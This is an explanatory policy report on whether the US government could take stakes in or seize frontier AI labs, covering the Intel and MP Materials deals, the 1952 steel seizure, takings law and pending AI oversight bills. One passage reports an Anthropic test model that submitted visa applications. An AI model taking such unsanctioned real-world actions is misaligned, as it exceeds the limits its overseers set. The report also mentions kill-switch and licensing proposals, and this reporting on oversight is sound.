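The Commerce Department took the shares as compensation for releasing the CHIPS Act money. Lutnick argued publicly that America should "get the benefit of the bargain". The act authorizes grants, loans and loan guarantees to encourage chip manufacturing but doesn't mention taking shares.

The government's best argument is probably that the act also lets the commerce secretary enter into agreements, including "other transactions", on terms the secretary considers appropriate. Giving the government shares could be one of those terms. This reading isn't absurd, since a lender can ask for warrants and a state can ask for a share of the profits from research it funds.

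Paisner replies that only Congress can make the government part owner of a public company, and that it has not done so for Intel. Congress did give the Treasury express authority to take warrants or shares when it rescued banks in 2008 and airlines in 2020. Paisner's other argument, that the government paid for its shares with money Intel was already due, is only partly right. By late June 2025 Intel had earned about $850 million that it had not yet received, but most of the remaining factory money still depended on future milestones.

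Intel warned investors that a court, Congress or a later administration could find all or part of the deal "unauthorized, void or voidable". But it is hard to find someone able and willing to challenge it. Taxpayers generally can't sue over how the government spends money, and a company that has accepted a deal under pressure may not want to reopen the dispute. Paisner sued on Intel's behalf in a Delaware state court in March 2026, and the Commerce Department moved the case to federal court in April, according to Bloomberg Law's *Intel’s Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026). A judge is due to hear the case on December 10.

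### Purchase promises, vetoes and a cut of sales

The Commerce Department has used grants to get shares in smaller companies too. In December 2025 it signed a preliminary agreement to put up to $150 million into xLight, a startup developing lasers for chipmaking machines, in exchange for a stake. In May 2026 it agreed to give about $2 billion to nine companies in the quantum computing market, also for shares (Deutscher, 2026, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*). GlobalFoundries, one of the nine, planned to give the government about 1% of its stock. A startup that needs the next payment to survive may do what officials ask even if the government's shares carry no votes, but a 1% shareholder has much less influence over an established manufacturer.

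The Pentagon's deal with MP Materials, which mines rare earths and makes magnets from them, ties the company to the government much more closely. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy $400 million of preferred stock and became the largest shareholder, with about 15% if it converts its holdings. It also guaranteed MP a price of $110 a kilogram for its main rare-earth product for ten years. If the market price is $60, the government pays the other $50. The Pentagon also promised to ensure MP can sell all the magnets from a new factory for a decade. A company would find it hard to ignore its largest shareholder when that shareholder also supports its prices and sales. Anthropic, by contrast, could refuse the Pentagon partly because it had so many other customers.

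The golden share in U.S. Steel is probably the most powerful of the government's holdings, although the government paid nothing for it and it pays no dividends. The president can veto a list of decisions, including moving the headquarters from Pittsburgh, sending jobs abroad and closing certain plants. When the Trump administration used the share to keep an unprofitable Illinois plant open, the veto worked like an order to continue production.

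A golden share in an AI developer could work the same way. If the company needed permission to withdraw a model from military use, officials could make it keep supplying that model, but they couldn't use the veto to make researchers train a better one. A veto over changes to the usage policy would only preserve the existing policy, so it wouldn't have helped the Pentagon in its dispute with Anthropic.

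The government got its golden share in U.S. Steel by using its power to block foreign takeovers. Trump made the share a condition of approving the company's purchase by Japan's Nippon Steel. The government can also review some foreign investments in AI labs, but no foreign buyer is trying to acquire all of OpenAI, so officials have no comparable approval to withhold.

The government asked Nvidia and its rival AMD for a share of sales rather than stock. The administration eased its controls on Nvidia's H20 chip only after the company agreed to hand over 15% of its H20 revenue from China, according to Axios' *Trump's drag on corporate America* (2025). AMD accepted the same percentage for a similar chip. Nvidia then reported no H20 sales to China for the quarter, so it owed the government nothing for that period. In December 2025 Trump approved sales of the stronger H200 chip to China and asked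 for 25%, according to Capacity's *Trump approves Nvidia’s H200 AI chip sales to China* (2025).

The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the export control statute forbids fees for considering a license application. In January 2026 the administration got around both bans by placing a 25% tariff on these chips when they enter the United States on their way to China. The tariff gives the government money but no say in how either company is run. Officials have control because they can refuse the export license.

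| Company | Money | Stake | Veto or vote | Legal authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | $8.87 billion in grants | 433.3 million shares, plus warrants | Must vote with the board, with exceptions | CHIPS Act, which a shareholder disputes |
| xLight | Up to $150 million, under a preliminary agreement | Shares; percentage not public | Not public | CHIPS Act |
| MP Materials | $400 million for stock, plus price and purchase guarantees | About 15% if converted | Influence comes mainly from the guarantees | Defense Production Act, Title III |
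| U.S. Steel | None | One golden share, with no dividends | Veto over named decisions; can name one director | Power to block foreign takeovers |
| Nvidia and AMD | Companies pay 15%, later 25%, on certain China sales | None | None | Export licensing, later an import tariff |

### The proposals for AI labs

On June 5, 2026, Trump said that "pieces could be given to the American public", which would become a partner of the AI companies. He named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a 50% public stake earlier that week, and Trump said he and Sanders were not far apart on the economics.

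They were much further apart on control. Sanders wants voting shares, and half the votes would normally let the government block most major decisions and bring it very close to being able to choose the directors. But OpenAI's nonprofit foundation kept the right to appoint the board when the company restructured in 2025, so a law would have to override that right before the government could replace the people in charge. Sanders also needs Congress to pass his bill, whereas a company can offer shares voluntarily. Half of OpenAI would be worth about $426 billion, based on CNBC's figures, which suggest that 5% was worth $42.6 billion.

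OpenAI had been discussing a voluntary stake with White House officials for more than a year. In April 2026 it proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI developers and businesses using AI, then distribute the returns to American households. OpenAI would donate between 1% and 5% of its equity, so taxpayers would not have to buy it, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*. Altman also suggested that the other leading AI companies give 5%, according to a Financial Times report cited in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026).

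The offer could be generous and still serve OpenAI's interests. A 5% donation costs far less than the 50% Sanders proposed, and it might reduce support for a larger demand. Asking rivals to give the same percentage would also keep OpenAI from bearing the cost alone.

Anthropic did not take part in the proposal, according to Tech Times. As of early July, it had not discussed a stake with the White House, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026).

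Little seems to have happened since. *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reported on October 1 that when TIME asked Trump about stakes in the two companies, he said, "I might. Maybe I could do that." By early December, no developer had announced a transfer of shares. If a developer donated shares, the government would not need money to buy them, but officials would still need legal authority to hold them, and Congress would have to authorize payments to households.

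### The case that a small stake gives little control

If OpenAI gave the government 5% on Intel's terms, officials could not choose a director, demand a different model or stop a release. The payments to the public would also be modest. The stake would be worth $42.6 billion, or about $330 for each of roughly 130 million households. If the fund holding it paid out 4% of its value a year, each household would get about $13 annually.

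The stake would also add little to the government's existing powers over purchasing and exports. In 2026, those powers gave officials more influence over Anthropic than 5% of the votes would have.

A government that wanted to control a lab would probably do better to negotiate specific rights than to acquire shares. It could ask for early access to new models, a veto over moving the weights abroad, or notice before the company withdraws a military service. A contract can include all of these without any shares, and a company might prefer giving up 5% of its equity to granting a veto. This suggests that the public argument about percentages is partly a distraction.

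### The case that it gives more than it seems to

The government is a shareholder that also regulates the company, buys its products and decides where it may sell them. Intel warned its other investors that the government's stake and its "substantial additional powers" over laws and regulations might discourage other companies from doing deals with Intel. Intel's executives could also start avoiding decisions that officials would dislike without being ordered to.

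A promise to stay passive also offers limited protection. Intel noted that only the Commerce Department had signed the agreement, that no other agency had promised to support it, and that enforcing a contract against the government is inherently uncertain. If OpenAI signed a similar agreement with Commerce, the Pentagon could still threaten OpenAI's contracts, and Trump could still criticize its chief executive, as he did Intel's.

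Ownership could instead make the government too lenient, which is the conflict of interest Axios raised. Suppose the government owned 5% of OpenAI, and delaying a dangerous model would reduce the company's value by 10%. The government would lose about $4.3 billion on paper if it ordered the delay. That is under 0.1% of annual federal spending, so the money alone should not stop a responsible official. Politics could be a bigger obstacle, because a president who had promised voters a dividend from AI might not want to explain why it had shrunk.

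Owning part of one lab but not its competitors would be worse. If the government held shares in OpenAI and none in Anthropic, every restriction on Claude could increase the value of the government's investment. Officials might have excellent security reasons for the restriction, but Anthropic and a judge would both have good grounds to question those reasons. Altman's proposal for all the leading labs to contribute would reduce this problem, but the government would still have a financial reason to favor those labs over new competitors and free models.

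Foreign customers might react badly too. Intel made 76% of its 2024 revenue outside the United States, and it warned that government ownership could bring additional regulation abroad. After the Fable 5 restrictions, a US government shareholding would give AI customers in allied countries another reason to look for a non-US supplier.

David Sacks objected that public stakes would fuse the companies with the government. The objection is more convincing if officials manage the stake directly than if an independent fund holds it. Congress could put nonvoting shares in such a fund and keep its managers separate from the people who test models, issue licenses and award contracts. That would remove much of the conflict of interest, though a president would still want the investment to do well. It would also remove most of the government's control, so an administration that wanted shares in order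 to influence the labs would have little reason to accept the fund.

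## Would the Constitution and the courts stop a takeover?

The courts would probably stop a president who seized a frontier lab without authority from Congress, but they would probably allow a seizure that Congress had authorized, provided the government paid for what it took. In either case the lab's engineers could quit, and a ruling might come only after officials had copied the model weights.

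### The steel seizure of 1952

In late 1951, during the Korean War, the steel companies and the United Steelworkers union could not agree on a new contract. The union put off a strike while a federal board proposed terms. The union accepted them, but the companies did not, and the union called a nationwide strike for April 9, 1952. President Truman believed a shutdown would endanger the troops in Korea. A few hours before the deadline, he ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running.

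Sawyer told the companies' presidents to stay on as managers for the United States. The companies obeyed under protest and sued. On April 30 a district judge ordered Sawyer to give up the mills, but an appeals court suspended that order the same day. The Supreme Court ruled six to three for the companies on June 2.

In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, Justice Hugo Black (1952) wrote for the Court that neither an act of Congress nor the Constitution authorized President Truman's seizure of the steel mills. Two statutes allowed seizures under certain conditions, but the government admitted that it had not met them. It called the requisition procedure in the Defense Production Act "much too cumbersome" for the crisis. Congress had also rejected a proposal in 1947 to let presidents seize plants in emergency labor disputes. Black did not accept Truman's position as commander in chief as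 a basis for the seizure, because he thought that taking private property to prevent a strike was a matter for lawmakers.

Lawyers now rely less on Black's opinion than on Justice Robert Jackson's concurrence in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*, which sorts presidential actions into three categories:

1. Congress has authorized the action. The president's power is at its greatest, and anyone challenging it has a heavy burden.
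2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. In this "zone of twilight", the result is likely to depend on events more than on legal theory.
3. The president is acting against the expressed or implied will of Congress. The president can win only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's control.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category because Congress had created its own procedures for taking property and Truman had bypassed them. The government pointed out that President Roosevelt had seized an aircraft plant in 1941, when Jackson was attorney general. Jackson thought the two cases were too different for the 1941 seizure to be a precedent. He added that a judge shouldn't treat a government lawyer's old press statements as authority, even if they were the judge's own.

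The decision leaves more room for presidential power in emergencies than its reputation suggests. Justice Tom Clark, who voted against Truman, thought that a president has extensive power in a grave national emergency if Congress has not laid down a procedure. Justice Harold Burton, who also voted against Truman, left open what a president could do about an imminent invasion or attack. Counting the three dissenters, five of the nine justices either accepted some emergency power or left the question open. A president who believed that an AI system was about to attack the country would rely heavily on those opinions.

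### Two hypothetical orders

Suppose a president orders the commerce secretary to take over a lab's data centers because the lab won't retrain its model for the Pentagon. The order cites the president's constitutional powers and no statute. Government lawyers would argue that the order falls in Jackson's second category, since Congress has never decided who should control frontier AI.

The lab would argue for the third category because Congress kept two narrower plant-seizure laws, each with its own procedure, when it let the Defense Production Act's requisition power lapse. That is close to the argument that beat Truman, and the lab would most likely win. Its case would be weaker if its model was already attacking the power grid and the president only wanted the machines off for a few days, because Congress has prescribed no procedure for such a short shutdown.

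Now suppose Congress passed a law that let the president take possession of a data center, with payment to the owners, after finding that the developer can't keep a dangerous model under control. An order under that law would fall in the first category, and the lab would have to show that the finding was inadequate or the law unconstitutional. Black wrote that Congress can authorize the taking of private property for public use, so the lab's better chance would be to persuade Congress not to pass the law. Democrats will control both chambers in 2027 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*), so President Trump would need their votes to pass it.

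A real order would probably rely on an old statute and stretch its meaning. The government would claim that the order fell in the first category, where Congress has authorized the president's action, but if a court rejected its reading of the statute, the order would have little else to support it. That is roughly what happened to the emergency tariffs.

### The plant-seizure laws still on the books

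Two laws still let a president take physical possession of a factory. In January 1991, days before the bombing of Iraq began, President George H. W. Bush cited one of them and the predecessors of the other in Executive Order 12742 (reproduced by CustomsMobile).

The older law, 50 U.S.C. 3816, comes from the Selective Service Act of 1948. Justice Clark faulted Truman for not trying it. It requires neither a war nor a declared emergency. The U.S. Code's *Utilization of industry* sets out how it works:

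1. Congress authorizes the purchase of "articles or materials" exclusively for the armed forces or the nuclear weapons program.
2. The president decides that national security requires prompt delivery and places an order with a company that can make them, or that could readily convert its facility to do so.
3. If the order exceeds $25 million, the armed services committees must have notice and 60 days of continuous session, during which either chamber can disapprove. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that a single chamber cannot veto executive action, so this right to disapprove is probably unenforceable.
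4. If the company refuses or fails to fill the order, the president may immediately take over its plant, mine or other facility and run it to produce what the government needs.

The other law, 10 U.S.C. 4882 (*Industrial mobilization*), has no spending threshold or waiting period, but it applies only in war or when war is imminent. It lets the president order products from a company and, if the company refuses, seize a plant that makes or could readily make arms, ammunition or "necessary supplies for the armed forces". Congress did not define "imminent" or say that the war must be declared. In April 2026 the D.C. Circuit treated the country as at war, so a president might have claimed then that the condition was met. Jackson was alarmed that presidents might gain control over industry at home by sending troops abroad, but he was writing about a president who had no statute to rely on.

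Both laws entitle the company to compensation for its goods and to rent for a seized plant. Disobeying an order under either law is punishable by up to three years in prison.

Neither law fits software well. A court would have to decide whether a model, or access to one, is an article, a material or a product. Congress included services in the Defense Production Act but did not mention them in these seizure provisions. A data center could plausibly be an "other facility" under the 1948 law, but it is harder to describe one as a plant that manufactures military supplies.

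Much of the computing power also belongs to cloud companies, and the 1948 law lets the president seize only a facility of the company that refused the order. If Anthropic refused an order, the government would need a separate reason to seize Amazon's building. Officials could send an order to Amazon instead, and Amazon might well comply, but that would give the government only the chips, not Anthropic's model.

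If the lab did own the building, officials might find the weights on its machines and argue that they could run the model there. But they would need researchers to train the next model, and neither law compels employees to stay. The criminal penalties are for companies and executives who disobey an order, so they would not apply to an engineer who resigned. jhallard thinks a government could reassign existing computing capacity within weeks if the receiving lab could use it. These laws would therefore be more useful for moving computing power to a cooperative lab than for making a defiant lab produce a new model.

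### What a takeover would cost

The Fifth Amendment allows the government to take private property for public use only if it pays just compensation. The public-use requirement would rarely protect a lab. In 2005 the Supreme Court let a Connecticut city take homes for private redevelopment, and national defense is much easier to justify as a public use.

Just compensation usually means the market value at the time of the taking. Anthropic listed its shares on November 19, 2026, so investors now set that value daily. By December 3 the company was worth nearly $2.2 trillion, according to ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommended about $1.07 trillion for defense that year. Buying Anthropic would cost about as much as two years of defense at that level,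 and buying 51% would cost about as much as one. Congress had not settled the budget by late November, when Senator Chris Coons expected a total closer to $1 trillion, according to Beinart's *Coons* (2026).

The compensation owed could vary by hundreds of billions of dollars depending on the date of the taking. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) gives a value of about $2 trillion at the opening price of $111.50, which implies about 18 billion shares. The whole company would have cost about $1.5 trillion at the $83 offer price and roughly $700 billion more two weeks later, at the December 3 price of $122.14. An administration might hope to push the price down by threatening to seize the company. Courts generally disregard changes in value caused by the planned taking, but those would be hard to separate from an ordinary fall in AI stocks.

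The government would also take over nearly $900 billion in computing commitments. Investors have presumably allowed for these in the share price, so they aren't simply an extra cost. But officials would have to either keep paying the suppliers or break the contracts and face more claims.

The government could spend less than it would on buying the company by taking one data center, or by copying the weights and leaving the lab with the originals. The Supreme Court held in 1984 that a trade secret can be property for which the government must pay, so the lab would probably be entitled to some compensation for the copy. The loss might resemble an unpaid license fee if officials used the copy only on classified networks, but the lab could lose much of its value if the copy leaked.

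The government does not have to pay before it takes the property, as long as the owner has a reliable way to claim compensation afterwards. In the first weeks, the price is therefore more a political obstacle than a legal one. However, Black noted that earlier cases had cast doubt on whether owners could recover money when officials took their property without authority. This was one reason the Court did not tell the steel companies to wait and sue for damages.

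### Free speech, secrecy and the right to quit

Payment would not settle objections based on free speech. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model and the text that people use it to write, but not the weights.

In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein challenged a licensing rule that kept him from freely publishing an encryption program. He won in the district court, which treated the software as speech. The appeals court did not extend that protection to object code, which gives instructions to a machine. The case set no binding precedent, but it suggests that a lab would have trouble defending its model weights as speech, because they are a vast file of numbers that nobody can read as an argument or an idea.

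A rule against releasing a model is harder to judge because it also affects what people can write with the model. Mark and Scher expect courts to accept a licensing system with proper procedural safeguards if Congress authorizes it in a new law. Both favor such restrictions, which may make them optimistic about how courts would rule.

They also support research secrecy but are less optimistic about it. A government that took over a lab would want to keep the lab's training methods from China. If it forbade researchers to publish them, courts would treat the ban as a classic prior restraint, an order that stops speech in advance and is presumptively unconstitutional. The government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety, which is difficult for a paper describing a slightly more efficient way to train models.

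The nearest precedent is the Atomic Energy Act, under which some information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even outside the government. In 1979 a federal judge relied on that act to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case about six months later, after another publication printed similar information. A judge may well accept secrecy for something frightening enough, but an injunction does little once other people know the secret.

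The government can impose secrecy much more easily on people who agree to it. Employees with security clearances sign away much of their freedom to publish. After a takeover, such agreements could bind employees who stayed, but not those who left before signing.

Even if the government owned every share of a lab, its engineers would be free to leave, because the Thirteenth Amendment bans involuntary servitude except as punishment for a crime. Congress could try to draft them, since the Supreme Court upheld the military draft in 1918. But Roosevelt asked Congress for a civilian labor draft in 1944 and 1945, during World War II, and never got one.

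### Earlier takeovers

The United States has taken control of companies many times, usually because a war had disrupted production or the company was about to fail.

| Case | Trigger | Legal basis | Duration | What happened to the owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railroads, 1917 | Wartime congestion | A 1916 law on transport in wartime | 26 months | They received compensation and got the railroads back in 1920 |
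| North American Aviation, 1941 | A strike at a military aircraft plant | The president's claimed emergency and military powers | About three weeks | They got the plant back |
| Montgomery Ward, 1944 | The retailer defied a wartime labor board | A 1943 law on labor disputes, and claimed war powers | About ten months for the main seizure | They got the stores back |
| Atomic energy, 1946 | The need for peacetime control of the bomb | The Atomic Energy Act | A near-total monopoly until a 1954 law allowed private reactors | The government already owned most of the industry |
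| AIG, 2008 | The insurer was close to collapse | The Federal Reserve's emergency lending power | About four years | They kept about 20%, and the government sold its shares to investors |
| General Motors, 2009 | Bankruptcy | The 2008 financial rescue law and a bankruptcy sale | About four and a half years | They lost their investment, and the government sold its shares to new investors |

These cases make a permanent seizure of a healthy lab look unlikely. In both world wars the government gave the companies back, and after the financial crisis it sold its shares as soon as it reasonably could. Anthropic also does not currently resemble AIG or General Motors, which needed rescuing, since it raised more than $107 billion around its stock market listing.

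A rescue would be the easiest legal route to control, because a company that needs the money will agree to the government's terms. AIG gave the government almost 80% of its shares in return for a loan that began at $85 billion. A large shareholder sued, and in 2015 a judge found that the Federal Reserve had no authority to demand the shares but awarded no damages, because the shares would have been worthless without the rescue. An appeals court threw out the case in 2017, ruling that the shareholder had no right to bring it. If the labs fail in the markets, as Schneier and Sanders think they might, their owners would have little bargaining power and could perhaps recover little in court.

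The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 is the closest precedent for a lasting national AI project. But the government had already paid for the bomb and owned the main factories, so it did not have to buy a trillion-dollar industry. Congress mostly had to decide whether civilians or the military would run the program.

The wartime seizures are also a poor guide to a lab takeover. In 1952 the steelworkers had accepted the federal board's terms, while the owners objected to government control. Workers at a lab might object more strongly than its shareholders, who would at least be paid. Wartime seizures also ended when the strike was settled or the war was won. Nobody knows when an emergency over superintelligence would end, so the owners could not count on getting their lab back.

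### Could a court act in time?

A judge might grant a lab a temporary restraining order within hours or days, but longer-lasting relief takes more time. Anthropic waited 27 days for Judge Lin to block the orders against it in 2026. Truman kept the steel mills for 55 days, even though the Supreme Court moved unusually quickly.

A district judge ruled against the government's 1944 seizure of Montgomery Ward stores, an appeals court reversed that ruling, and the government returned the stores before the Supreme Court could decide the case.

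A steel mill returned after 55 days is still valuable, but a frontier model might by then have a better competitor, and officials could have copied its weights on the first day. A judge could order them to delete the copies, but neither the judge nor the lab could easily check whether any remained on a classified network. The lab would therefore need to go to court before the government obtained the weights, which would be difficult if it learned of the seizure only when federal agents arrived at the data center.

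Secrecy would also make the case harder to win. The government could show the judge classified evidence that the company's lawyers were not allowed to see. Judges also tend to defer to officials on national security, as the D.C. Circuit did in Anthropic's case. Jackson would have given a president wide latitude to use force against the outside world, but not in a domestic dispute between industry and labor. Government lawyers would argue that a model that can break into foreign networks is a matter of defense, while the lab would call it a contract dispute.

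The company might also choose not to sue. Intel gave up shares under pressure, and Anthropic negotiated over the June export restrictions. A public company's shareholders can object when its directors give in, and Anthropic's shareholders now include Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, which can afford good lawyers. But the shareholder lawsuit over Intel suggests that the government might get what it wants long before a court rules.

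Researchers might cooperate without being ordered to. Mark and Scher note that physicists led by Leo Szilard had begun withholding papers on nuclear fission by 1940 because they feared a German bomb. If a lab's staff became as frightened of what they were building, they might give the government more control than it could have won in court.

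## How likely is consolidation?

The government is unlikely to bring frontier AI development into a single project by the end of 2028. Binding federal control over the release of new models is considerably more likely, and members of Congress have drafted bills that would create it. Federal ownership of a lab would probably require one of the companies to fail first.

### Three outcomes and how to recognize them

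People call all of these "nationalization", so it helps to give each one a test that an outsider could apply on a particular date.

- Federal ownership. The government holds more than half of the votes in a frontier developer, or owns its weights and data centers. The 5% stake that OpenAI proposed would not count.
- Binding control. A developer breaks the law if it trains or releases a new model after federal officials have said no. Voluntary testing does not count, however hard officials push for it.
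- A single project. One body under federal direction decides what the country's largest training runs are for, and at least two of the leading labs have stopped training frontier models of their own.

None of these had happened by early December 2026. The Commerce Department's June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came closest to binding control, but it covered two models and lasted eighteen days. The Genesis Mission is described as a national project, but the leading labs still train their own models.

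One outcome doesn't have to lead to another, since officials could license the labs, or merge them under contract, without owning any of them.

### The June order on new models

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, created a voluntary review for developers. Under the order's text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models are "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

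NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* reports that the earlier draft, which the White House shelved in May, allowed up to 90 days. NHPR traces the administration's growing interest in safety partly to April, when Anthropic limited the release of Mythos Preview because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

Section 3(c) says that nothing in that section authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. Officials therefore can't cite the review as a source of power over releases, but they keep whatever powers other laws give them. The Commerce Department used export law against Anthropic ten days after Trump signed the order.

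That made it harder to believe that the framework was "voluntary". In late July, officials were close to finishing it, but *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) still listed as open questions whether it was truly voluntary, how the review would work and which models it would cover.

### The Super Intelligence Force

In late September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point pledge on independent audits and internal controls. Duball described the pledge as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. On October 4, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI, which he has tried to rename "super intelligence".

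Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force. The other leaders are Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, Scott Kupor of the Office of Personnel Management, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who wrote the memo calling Anthropic a security risk. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, according to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

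The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) pointed out the next day that Trump had not said what powers the task force would have. No statute created the task force, so its power over companies comes mostly from the agencies its members run. Ferguson's agency, for example, can sue companies that deceive consumers, and it has long treated broken privacy promises as deception. A lab that publicly promised an outside audit and never arranged one might face a similar case, which would make the voluntary pledge partly enforceable.

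The task force adopted its charter on October 15, starting a 120-day period that ends on February 12, 2027. Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the task force also commissioned a study from the president's science advisers. The study will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and the control and accountability of models.

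The leaders also warned companies that delays in reporting incidents "will not be tolerated". They gave the warning in the week of their first case, which involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), Michael is to build a system for labs to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards). But by the White House's account, the leaders did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

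In December the companies added deadlines to the September pledge. Each agreed to form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by December 31. By January 31, each is to have minimum internal standards in place and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that nobody has set a date for the auditors to finish.

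These arrangements could give officials much better information about the labs, which would help a later president who wanted to take control of them. But a government project would also need data centers, researchers and a training budget, and Trump has not announced any of these for the task force.

### What Trump has said about regulation

Some of Trump's statements suggest that consolidation is likely and others suggest that it isn't, sometimes within the same speech or document. Three of the remarks below come from the Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* and Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations*, all from fall 2026.

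| Date in 2026 | Toward government control | Toward leaving companies alone |
|---|---|---|
| May | – | Worried that a planned order would cost American companies their lead |
| June 2 | Asked for up to 30 days of early access to new models | Ruled out using that review for mandatory licensing |
| September 14 | – | Called fears that AI will destroy humanity a "hoax" |
| Late September | Announced a pledge that he has called "morally binding" | Left the pledge voluntary |
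| Early November | "I don't mind guardrails" | Added that they must not leave the country far behind China |
| November 19 | Said AI's "bad elements" need careful management | "We oppose any form of robust regulation" |

Trump has resisted general rules fairly consistently this year. He has been much more willing to let officials pressure individual companies, as they did with Anthropic and Intel. His dislike of regulation is therefore a good reason to expect him to resist a licensing law, but a weaker reason to expect him to leave a particular lab alone in a crisis.

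### What Congress is considering

Three bills would give the government more lasting control over frontier models. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would do the least, because it sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go much further by requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Both would rely on independent organizations to check the models. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. This overstates the current legal position, because developers can still refuse the June review, but after what happened to Fable 5 they may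 not see much difference.

The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before anyone, including the developer's own staff, uses them. Convergence Analysis had counted a similar arrangement among the more severe forms of oversight. The commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The act would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against other people or companies.

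The SAFE AI Act is also the only one of these bills that deals directly with how fast AI improves. It would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation control over training as well as release. The center could make a developer set and keep to limits on the growth of its models' capabilities, or on what goes into building them. It could also require a certain level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would let it ban fully automated AI research.

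All of this would leave the labs privately owned. Hashim and colleagues mention no power to take a lab's shares or property in any of the three bills. The sponsors' announcement, Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), emphasizes civil penalties and emergency authority to stop dangerous models. Sanders has proposed public ownership in a separate bill.

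Other proposals are narrower. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Anthropic has circulated its own draft, which would let the government block a model only if at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. A new law could therefore reduce the government's control if it replaced broad powers that are in doubt with a clear but narrow one.

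### Could any of the bills pass?

Congress has advanced few of its many AI bills. Eleven cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). That month, the Senate had no timetable for voting on John Kennedy's kill-switch bill, Josh Hawley's safety bill or Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

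Any bill that hasn't passed will lapse when the new Congress begins in January 2027, so its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Democrats will then control both chambers, which should make hearings and committee votes easier to get. Democrats will still need Republican support, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. The SAFE AI Act had one Republican sponsor in December, Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who co-led the original FRONTIER Act, had not formally joined the revised version.

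Even a successful bill might come too late to affect the next few years. Under the SAFE AI Act, the commerce secretary would almost immediately get emergency power to halt models, but most of the other measures would take effect 18 months after enactment. If Trump signed it on July 1, 2027, those measures would start on January 1, 2029, after the period in which Aschenbrenner expected a government AGI project and just before the next president took office.

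### Forecasts and polls

Good forecasts of consolidation are scarce. Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, said in June 2026 that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize" the labs, and that he had been telling technology executives for six months that it would happen to them. Fortune quoted no probability or date from him. Aschenbrenner gave a date but no probability, and Altman's "super likely" could refer to a wide range of probabilities. Nobody can properly score or average predictions like these.

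Polls are more precise, but they measure what people want rather than what the government will do. Their results also depend heavily on the question asked.

| Poll | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Verasight, June 2026, 1,690 US adults | Forcing AI companies to transfer 50% of their stock to a public fund | 69% support |
| The same Verasight survey | Letting the government block AI systems considered too risky | 81% support |
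| Napolitan News Service, August 2025, 1,000 people | Whether it is appropriate for the government to take a significant stake in a private company | 23% call it appropriate, 56% disapprove |
| The same Napolitan survey | The government's stake in Intel | 43% in favor, 38% opposed |
| PUP Research, August 2025 | Whether the government "should have a stake" in national-security firms that receive taxpayer support | 62% in favor |

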